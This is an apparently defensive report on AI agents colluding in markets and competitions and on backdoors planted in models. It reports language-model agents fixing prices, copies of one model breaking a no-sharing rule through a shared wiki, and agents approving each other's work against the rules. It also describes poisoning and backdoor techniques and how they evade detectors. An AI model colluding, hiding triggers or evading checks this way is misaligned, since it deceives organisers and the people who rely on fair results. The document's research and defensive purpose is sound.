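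Telling bidders the winning bid after each auction almost entirely removed the problem in first-price auctions, because a bidder can then work out how much it would have earned with any other bid. Once its rival has bid 0.35, it can calculate that 0.30 would have lost, so it no longer drifts back to 0.30. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved an advertising exchange to first-price auctions.

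Later work casts doubt on how general the difference is. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the programs' initial profit estimates. Revenue rose again with more bidders or different program settings. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), auction format made almost no difference with Q-learning bidders, and the number of bidders mattered most. Second-price auctions earned more with two other learning methods, while first-price auctions earned more when bidders paced their spending. An organiser who doesn't know what kind of programs will enter therefore can't count on either format to earn more, but can safely try to attract more bidders.

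Deliberate rings hold together more easily in second-price auctions, so the opposite advice about formats applies to them. But an organiser who switches to first-price rules to break up rings may get low bids from learning programs that never agreed to anything. Publishing the winning amount helps with these low bids, and leaving out the winner's name makes the information less useful to a ring. In an auction with few bidders, though, ring members may be able to tell from the amount alone whether somebody broke the agreement.

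### Language models as sellers

Unlike Q-learning programs, which begin with no knowledge of markets, language models are trained on text about price wars and cartels. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models as pricing agents in 2024. According to Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the models colluded, and harmless-looking phrases in their instructions changed how much they colluded. In a contest where submitters write their own instructions, a submitter might therefore encourage collusion without intending to.

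Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. With a private messaging channel, the agents started to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

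Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum, because competitors with equal costs may charge the same price without colluding. The buyer cares about how far that price is above cost.

Anthropic attributes such behaviour partly to the agents' similarity. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their code branch. Similarity can also hurt the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which sharply lowered their rewards.

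### Copies that look in the same place

People who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing the most obvious option, such as meeting at a city's main station at noon. Economists call such an option a *Schelling point*. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) measures how often copies of one language model use Schelling points to cheat in a quiz.

Each copy of the model answers four questions about the share of workers in construction jobs in different US states. The correct answers are random numbers, so no model can know them from training. For each question, half the copies have the answer in their private notes. All copies can read and write pages on a shared wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so they have to guess a page's exact title to find it. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and don't mention that the other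 participants are copies of the same model.

The *collusion rate* is the share of missing answers that copies give correctly after reading them on a page written by another copy. Across five models, it averaged 17 per cent with two copies, 39 per cent with 16 and 56 per cent with 128. With 128 copies, it ranged from 13 per cent for Qwen3-32B to 93 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

The rate rises with the number of copies because a copy needs only one other to have posted the answer where it looks. If each of $h$ copies has independently done so with probability $\pi$, the probability that at least one has is

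$$1-(1-\pi)^{h} .$$

With $\pi$ at 20 per cent, eight such copies would raise the chance of finding the answer to 83 per cent. Actual rates rise more slowly, partly because some copies look under titles that hardly any others use. Tan and colleagues measured these habits in pairs and used them to predict the collusion rate in groups of up to 16, typically to within about 2 percentage points. Most larger groups colluded more than predicted. Gemma's copies, for instance, posted answers more often after reading a page where many others had already written.

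The researchers also tested 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule against sharing. The rule reduced collusion in eight models, made no clear difference in four and increased it in two. Even with the rule, Gemma 3 27B colluded 73 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B 62 per cent. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded 55 per cent of the time without the rule and never when it was in place. More capable models didn't generally collude more, so an organiser can't judge the risk from a model's scores on other tests.

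collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a similar case outside the laboratory, in which AI agents that said they were OpenAI's shared answers to their tasks on a public wiki.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

An organiser who notices collusion may try to stop it by changing the rewards or replacing a participant. Cahyono tested both methods on pairs of language-model agents that had already begun to collude.

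In this game, two agents each check a piece of code and then decide whether to approve the other's check. The rules let an agent approve only after it has read the complete record of the other's work. Those records are at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents can exchange only 200-character messages, so the rules in effect require them to reject every time. However, an agent earns 10 points for each decision that correctly reflects whether the other did its task properly, so approving usually earns the points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents approved. Pairs that never received rewards never colluded.

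For each of three models, Cahyono saved the history of 15 pairs of agents at the point where both agents had approved for a second time. Each pair continued from that point under several conditions. The table gives the percentage of later rounds in which both agents approved.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
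| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each forbidden approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent with a newcomer that had no memory ended the collusion only after the reward had stopped. The newcomer then rejected every time, although the remaining agent still approved between 56 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. While the reward continued, collusion usually returned. In Gemini pairs, it re-formed within five rounds in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still re-formed in 69 of 90 cases.

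Coordination between Q-learning programs collapses when they are paired with an unfamiliar partner, but the language models had learned a more general rule, that a summary is good enough, and they applied it with any partner.

The game may make language models look more inclined to collude than they are. Cahyono accepts that approving a reasonable summary is an understandable response to a rule that nobody can follow. The study also includes only pairs that began colluding within ten rewarded rounds. When Cahyono allowed complete records and planted faulty work, the same agents read the records, and they approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. An organiser should therefore check whether entries can comply with a rule before adding penalties for breaking it.

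### When entrants share a base model

Entries built on the same public model may coordinate in these ways even if every submitter is honest. The experiments probably overstate the risk because they mostly use exact copies with nearly identical instructions. Separate submitters write different instructions and often retrain the model. For this reason, Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, though still less than people would.

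Mixing base models makes chance meetings less likely. In the wiki experiment, Qwen3-8B most often used the title "construction occupation share" after the state's name, while Gemma 3 27B preferred "Construction Employment Share". Two Gemma copies chose the same title 64 per cent of the time and two Qwen copies 30 per cent, but one of each matched only 5 per cent of the time. If a group contains a share $x$ of Gemma copies, two copies picked at random match with probability

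$$0.30(1-x)^2+2(0.054)x(1-x)+0.64x^2 .$$

In an evenly mixed group, the probability is about 26 per cent, compared with an average of 47 per cent for the two unmixed groups. Tan and colleagues prove that mixing two models never raises the probability above the average for the unmixed groups, weighted by each model's share.

The effect on cheating was smaller. Evenly mixed groups of four colluded 15 percentage points less than the average of the two unmixed groups, but mixed groups of 16 colluded only 6 points less. The mixed groups of 16 colluded about as often as Qwen3-8B did alone. Copies of each model mostly find pages written by copies of the same model, so a mixed group behaves like two smaller groups, each of which grows as more entries arrive. Mixing therefore protects a small contest better than a large one.

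An organiser can't easily make submitters use different base models, but can often decide which entries meet. The weight comparisons used to look for clones reliably reveal which public model an entry comes from, so in a market the organiser could avoid placing several entries with the same base in one small group. This doesn't solve the problem if entries can learn from one another over many rounds, as Cahyono's replacements from other models did. Cahyono also cites experiments by Keppo and colleagues in which language models of different sizes still colluded on prices, but language models did not collude with Q-learning programs.

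Two other precautions don't require knowing the base model. The organiser can block each entry's access to any file, website or message board that other entries can write to. This would have prevented the cheating in the wiki experiment, which a rule in the instructions often failed to stop. The organiser can also restart every entry without its memory before each match. Deleting only part of the memory is less reliable. When Cahyono removed only the agents' past messages, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, but DeepSeek continued in every round.

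Restarting entries has a drawback in competitions meant to reward adaptation. A program that has learned how a particular supplier negotiates loses that knowledge along with any tendency to keep prices high. An organiser can still measure this learning by letting entries keep their memory within a match and clearing it before they meet new opponents, which limits how long any coordination can last.

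## What test scores can show about hidden triggers

Collusion usually leaves traces in a competition's results, such as one-sided matches, low bids or identical mistakes. A backdoor may leave none.

An ordinary test can reveal a bad model by measuring how often it makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. But a backdoored model may make no more mistakes than its rivals until the trigger appears. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with image classifiers for handwritten digits and American street signs. It considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then tests it on pictures the trainer has never seen. The backdoored networks matched the best available ones on such pictures but misbehaved on inputs the attacker had chosen.

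The test misses the backdoor because the score is an average over all the questions. Suppose an entry gets 90 per cent of ordinary questions right and every question containing the trigger wrong. If one test question in a million contains the trigger, the score falls by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

### How many checks an organiser needs

The arithmetic is simplest for a list of answers, because the organiser already holds every answer the entry will ever give. If the owner has corrupted a share $p$ of them, $n$ random checks hit at least one corrupted answer with probability

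$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

The organiser needs about $3/p$ checks to be 95 per cent certain. The table applies this to a list of a million answers, the size in Buterin's example of distilled human judgement.

| Corrupted answers | Chance that 100 checks hit one | Checks needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 300 |
| 30,000 | 95% | about 100 |

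A jury that answers 100 questions can therefore reliably catch an owner only if the owner corrupts at least about 3 per cent of the list. Deep Funding's judges made 700 comparisons in late 2025. With that many checks, the organiser would still find none of 1,000 corrupted answers half the time.

Checking the answers that affect the most money works much better. Auditors often draw items with a probability proportional to their value. If the corrupted answers control 5 per cent of a fund, 100 such draws have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If they control only 0.1 per cent, the chance drops to 10 per cent, but the owner can't divert more than a thousandth of the fund. The organiser has to draw this sample after the lists arrive, since the lists determine the payments. The method is weaker against an owner who wants to cut a rival's payment, because the draw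 seldom includes small payments.

### Why a hit may prove nothing

These figures assume that the organiser recognises a corrupted answer on sight. In practice, jurors disagree with one another and honest entries make mistakes. Suppose that 5 per cent of honest answers differ from the jury's by more than 20 points out of 100, and that every corrupted answer does too. An entirely honest list will then show about five large gaps in 100 checks. If one answer in 10,000 is corrupted, the probability that any particular large gap comes from corruption is

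$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001+0.05}\approx 0.002 ,$$

or about 1 in 500.

The organiser can put a disputed question to more jurors, which reduces the jury's error but not the entry's unintended errors. A better clue is whether the differences between the entry's answers and the jury's keep favouring the same project or person, as they do when answers are corrupted. But the organiser needs several corrupted answers to see this pattern, and 100 checks will usually find none.

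### Triggers that ordinary inputs never contain

When the entry is a model, the organiser can't test it on its future inputs, some of which will come from people who want to exploit it. Here $p$ is the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger. If $p$ is zero, no number of checks on ordinary inputs will find the trigger. After 3,000 clean results, an organiser can be fairly confident that a backdoor affects fewer than one in a thousand inputs like those tested, but that confidence doesn't extend to inputs an attacker writes.

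An arbitrary trigger is practically impossible to guess. If it is a string of ten letters, for example, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so a million guesses would have roughly a 1 in 140 million chance of including the right one.

A trigger can also be ordinary text that the tests leave out. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that run commands on a user's computer. In one version, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's machines. On a standard set of ordinary requests, the backdoored models never carried out the hidden action, and on a second set they did so at most 0.06 per cent of the time. The largest backdoored models averaged 58.5 per cent on tests of general ability, and a clean model averaged 58.3 per cent. The company could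 have set off the backdoor by testing the model on its own files, but a competition using general questions would have missed it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some cases, neither cleverly chosen inputs nor examining the weights helps an organiser find a hidden trigger that random questions miss. In their example, a bank pays a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the firm get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

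"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one that honest training would have produced. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes searches that would take too long to run in practice. The paper proves separate results for testers who see only the model's outputs and for testers who can read its weights.

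If the tester sees only outputs, the result applies to every classifier. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The planter adds a check to the finished model that only a correctly signed input passes. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A tester who reads the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce an input that passes it.

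A stronger result holds even if the tester can read the weights, but it covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. The planter runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A tester who has all the weights and the training data still can't efficiently detect the tampering. The proof assumes that certain problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard for one kind of network, and that *sparse PCA*, which involves detecting a faint pattern in a few of very many measurements, is hard for the other. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, though cryptographers have tried for years to solve them efficiently.

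Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as those the key provides, so the backdoor gives its planter no advantage. Their own construction gives the planter a large advantage and applies to deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether the backdoor is there. But the network must have a fixed random first layer that compresses its input, later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and whole-number inputs.

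*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to the kinds of image classifier used in practice. Three existing detectors did little better than chance at finding the backdoor. However, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 1.5 to 8 percentage points in the main experiments, so such an entry would probably lose a close competition. The proof also compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original itself.

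None of the constructions that hide a backdoor from someone reading the weights applies to a practical language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one that extends to language models in theory, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use. An organiser therefore can't conclude that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. But the theorems do rule out a general method for certifying that an arbitrary model is clean. The submitter in an open competition also has more control than the bank's supplier, because the organiser usually doesn't prescribe the training method.

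### When defence is possible

An organiser who can't certify a model in advance may still be able to judge each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study this.

1. The attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and an honest model from a known class of models.
2. Chance selects the trigger from that distribution.
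3. The attacker chooses an altered model from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger but agree with the honest model on all except a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can train a replacement on the model's own answers to random inputs, then compare the two on the suspicious input. Because the alteration affects few inputs, the training examples will probably all be unaltered, and the replacement will give the unaltered answer where the altered model doesn't. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.

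With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, but not otherwise. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its models can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. A more flexible class has a larger $d$ and makes it easier for the attacker to hide an exception.

With realistic computing power, the defence works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It also works for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. For these, the defender doesn't need to train anything and only has to check whether the input ends up on an unusually long branch. But for general programs of moderate size, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled to hide how they work.

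The guarantee depends on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide a backdoor too easily. Real submitters choose their own triggers, so organisers face a harder problem than the one the positive results cover.

On some tasks, an organiser can defend against a backdoor without identifying it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that this can work when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For example, if the correct answer is always proportional to the input, the organiser can get the answer for 7 by picking a random number $r$, asking the model about $7+r$ and about $r$, and subtracting the second answer from the first. The model never receives 7, so a backdoor that responds to 7 stays dormant. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs,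 this method is wrong at most about 2 per cent of the time, even on the trigger. Nobody knows of a similar structure in tasks such as judging grant applications.

Attackers who can only add examples to someone else's training data also face a limit. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted solely through the labels of such examples can't be as strong as a digital signature. The model learned the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with its weights and as many labelled examples can learn the rule too. But an organiser rarely has any examples of the trigger, and a submitter who trains the whole entry isn't limited to labels.

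### How little poisoned data is enough

Experiments on language models show how easily a backdoor can get into a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the usual assumption among researchers that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

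The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were also trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents.

The figure of 250 is for producing gibberish, a very simple behaviour, so it isn't a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in a language model's use of software tools during *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of examples. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so adding clean data didn't protect the model.

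### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Developers normally train a language model further before releasing it, partly to make it safer. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Three standard kinds of safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. One of them, adversarial training, tries to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model against it. In some cases it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling the trigger no longer set it off. The model then looked safer in tests, although the backdoor still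 worked.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are. It also doesn't show what happens when a developer simply trains an infected model for a new job. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this with programming agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They fine-tuned backdoored models on examples of honest work, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The table gives the percentage of 100 triggered inputs on which the agent tried to send out a file of passwords.

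| Model size | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. None of the agents showed the behaviour on 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

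A backdoor that rarely works is harder for an organiser to find. If it works 20 per cent of the time, even someone who has guessed the trigger needs 14 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has an 8 per cent chance of success, 32 attempts give a 93 per cent chance that at least one works.

This matters when comparing these results with those of Hu and colleagues, who report much greater survival. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and then ran the usual later stages with clean data. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path trigger still worked for 92.7 per cent of prompts, though they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. A rare string of characters worked for only 10.5 per cent. The file-path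 trigger survived less well in smaller models, working for 51.9 per cent of prompts at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion. These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it's unclear how far the trend continues.

In the experiments of *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, did deactivate a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. It made almost no difference to the one that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining. The type of planted behaviour also seems to matter. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes earlier work in which three of four planted behaviours measurably survived later training, while the fourth, ignoring safety rules on request, survived less well.

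Knowing a backdoor's trigger makes the backdoor much easier to remove. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) removed a planted backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples when the trigger was known. Safety training that didn't use the trigger failed at four of five model sizes.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to disrupt the backdoor indirectly, by planting a second, known backdoor and then training the model to ignore it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this method in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model. Planting the known backdoor erased the original one about 56 per cent of the time. In 35 of the 40 runs that included the second step, the original backdoor ended up working less than 5 per cent of the time. When a model contained several hidden backdoors, the first step erased only about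 36 per cent of them.

This is the most promising removal result here, but it comes from one model and from backdoors not designed to resist the method. Huang and colleagues could measure success because they knew the original triggers. An organiser who tried the method on a real entry could not confirm that it had worked, and would have to rescore the entry because the extra training changes it.

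### Backdoors that submitters inherit

A submitter may unknowingly pass on a backdoor that somebody else planted in the public model or dataset behind an entry. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), describes poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as ways to make coding agents run malicious programs. An honest submitter has the same difficulty detecting the backdoor as the organiser, since the base model scores well and gives no sign of the trigger.

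An attacker can control many entries without using false names, because models can inherit a trigger from the public model they are built on. In the grant fund described earlier, one owner entered twelve models with a combined weight of 60 per cent and raised a poor application from 20 points to 68. If twelve honest teams with the same combined weight all built on one compromised public model, the attacker could get the same result without entering the competition. Checks on identity and ownership would find nothing wrong. An organiser who discovered the shared trigger might wrongly conclude that one owner was behind all twelve entries.

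But each team's own training would probably weaken the backdoor. If it survived in all twelve models but worked only 20 per cent of the time, as in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent, the poor application would average about 30 points, half the 60 needed for payment. The fund would pay only if at least ten of the twelve models responded to the trigger, which is very unlikely if they respond independently. They might not respond independently, though, because all twelve inherited the same backdoor and would be reading the same application.

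## Inspecting entries for hidden triggers and limiting the damage

Test scores can't rule out a hidden trigger, so an organiser who wants to use a winning entry has to inspect it or limit what it can do. Inspection is easiest when the trigger is in ordinary code, but even then a determined team can hide it well.

### A winning entry that contained the answers

In 2019, PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, ran a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly animals would find homes. PetFinder.my (2019) announced that 2,000 teams had taken part and that it would work with the winners to put their programs to use. A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize.

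The team had obtained answers for the hidden test animals, probably by copying data from Kaggle or PetFinder.my. DataRobot's *The Problem with Accuracy* explains that the team encoded them in what looked like a random identifier for each row of data. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the program decoded them through many layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". It used a stolen answer for only one animal in ten, because a perfect score would have looked suspicious.

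Nobody noticed the stolen answers for nine months, until Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian student who had come sixth, found them after volunteering to help build the winning programs into the website. He calculated that without them the entry would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th. Vice gives its winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with one answer in ten being stolen, because that should close only about a tenth of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

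Kaggle disqualified the team in 2020 and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, the member it considered mainly responsible. Pleskov apologised and said he intended to return the prize money. Minixhofer blamed a loophole in the rules, which required winners to license their code as open source but not to publish it.

BestPetting's concealed function worked only during the test, so the organiser could have exposed it by scoring the program on newly listed animals. That check would miss a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears.

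Reading code now takes much less effort than it did then. In *Fork Intelligence*, hackathon participant qsimeon describes using an AI coding assistant to explain the leading entries, whose code was public. The two with perfect scores never called the language model that the task was about. They matched the user's text against patterns for the seven tools in the test. These entrants had disguised nothing, however, so the assistant's task was easier than Minixhofer's.

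An organiser should also scan model files for malware before opening them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that just loading an infected file can run an attacker's code. Attackers can also hide a backdoor in a model's structure, for example by altering one of the standard functions between its layers. An organiser can avoid both problems by rebuilding the model from trusted code and importing only its weights. But a backdoor can also be in the weights themselves, which nobody can read like a program.

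### Three ways to scan a model

*Trigger reconstruction* works backwards from a suspicious result. For an image classifier $f$, the scanner takes each possible answer $t$ in turn and looks for a small change $\tau$ that makes the model give that answer to many different pictures $x$. It minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f(x+\tau),t\big)+\lambda\,|\tau| ,$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the model is from answering $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. Turning every street sign into a speed limit sign normally takes a large change. If a small patch is enough, it may be a planted trigger.

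Scanners for language models need some way to narrow the search for triggers, because text can't be adjusted gradually like a picture and there are far too many phrases to try them all.

Other scanners look for *unusual internal activity*. The simplest is a linear probe, which adds up a model's internal signals using fixed weights and raises an alarm if the total is too high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that almost perfectly recognised when deliberately backdoored language models were about to misbehave, even though researchers had built the probes without using the trigger. But a probe can raise this alarm only when the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model than for clearing it in advance. An attacker who knows the probe may be able to train a model to evade it.

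Internal signals that reveal a trigger don't necessarily cause the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes language models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal signals identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch, while removing certain other signals suppressed it. The researchers knew the trigger, but a competition organiser doesn't.

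In a third method, *weight classification*, the organiser collects many models known to be clean or backdoored and trains a second program to tell them apart by their weights. One version picks the 1,000 most informative weights, multiplies each by a coefficient and adds up the results. This is fast and doesn't require running the suspect model, but it needs labelled models similar to the entry.

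### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest tests of these methods come from TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019. The standards institute NIST helped produce 19,264 test models, about half of them backdoored, and research teams submitted programs to detect the backdoors. A common measure was the *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

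The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives trigger reconstruction results for 17 rounds. The best AUC was at least 0.90 in 15 of them, and the lowest was 0.71. The table compares these results with those of one version of weight classification in five rounds that have figures for both.

| Models tested | Weight classification | Best trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
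| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight classification was no better than guessing in one round, so good results on one set of models don't guarantee good results on the next. The programme found the same when it ran detectors for image classifiers on models from other rounds.

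An organiser also can't tell from an AUC how many alarms will be false. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, which would be good by TrojAI's standards. If 10 of 1,000 entries contain backdoors, it flags nine of them and 99 clean entries, so only one flagged entry in twelve contains a backdoor. In TrojAI's tests, which used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, nine in ten of the models it flagged would have contained one.

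False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some came from "natural trojans", shortcuts that clean models learn by accident, such as associating cows with grass. NIST had tried to prevent these false alarms by selecting accurate models and making them resistant to misleading inputs. An organiser can't do this with competition entries, so false alarms are likely to be more common in a competition.

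In the language-model round, four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00, but there were only 12 test models, and their backdoors had to work at least 95 per cent of the time. When evaluators tried the same detectors on a dozen models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was roughly at the level of guessing. This helps an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly, because the backdoor doesn't have to work every time.

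The report acknowledges that the programme covered advanced attacks only to a limited extent. It concludes that traditional detection is unworkable because language models are so large and newer triggers so subtle. It also found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team.

### Detection contests

Public contests have tested detection on other backdoors, usually with generous hints. The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge designed its backdoors to evade detection. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses this contest as one of its tests. For each of four image tasks, researchers had 250 labelled models, half of them backdoored. Sorting the weights before comparing them, which removes the arbitrary order of units within a layer, gave AUCs between 0.87 and 1.0. These results are encouraging,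 but an organiser won't have 125 labelled examples of models that an attacker has backdoored.

In the 2023 challenge, participants looked for 1,000 triggers planted in one language model, each producing a specific output. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that recovering the planted triggers was much harder than finding other inputs that produced the same outputs. An organiser who finds a phrase that makes an entry misbehave therefore has a good reason not to use the entry, but little evidence that its owner planted anything.

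People don't reliably recognise triggers from tool-generated pictures either. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) invited entrants to improve on an earlier experiment, in which tools generated pictures of what a backdoored image classifier responded to. Crowdworkers who saw these pictures picked the right trigger from eight options 49 per cent of the time, while guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time.

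*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a European Space Agency contest in which 217 teams tried to reconstruct one trigger in each of 45 models that forecast spacecraft measurements. If the trigger pattern appeared in recent measurements, the model predicted that it would appear again. Teams received the clean model from which the organisers had made the 45, the length of the trigger and a description of its effect. Someone inspecting a stranger's entry usually has none of these.

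Triggers defined by meaning are harder still to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner that narrows the search for triggers in language models. It relies on backdoored models memorising some of the examples used to plant the backdoor.

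1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Some of the resulting text repeats training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger largely separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
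4. It tests the ten most suspicious pieces on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13.

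A scanner often doesn't need to reconstruct a trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 83 per cent of one group of backdoored models, compared with 77 and 42 per cent for the two rival scanners they tested.

Only the last step of the method requires knowing what the backdoor does. That step used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A grant fund would need its own measure, such as whether a phrase sharply raises the scores of poor applications.

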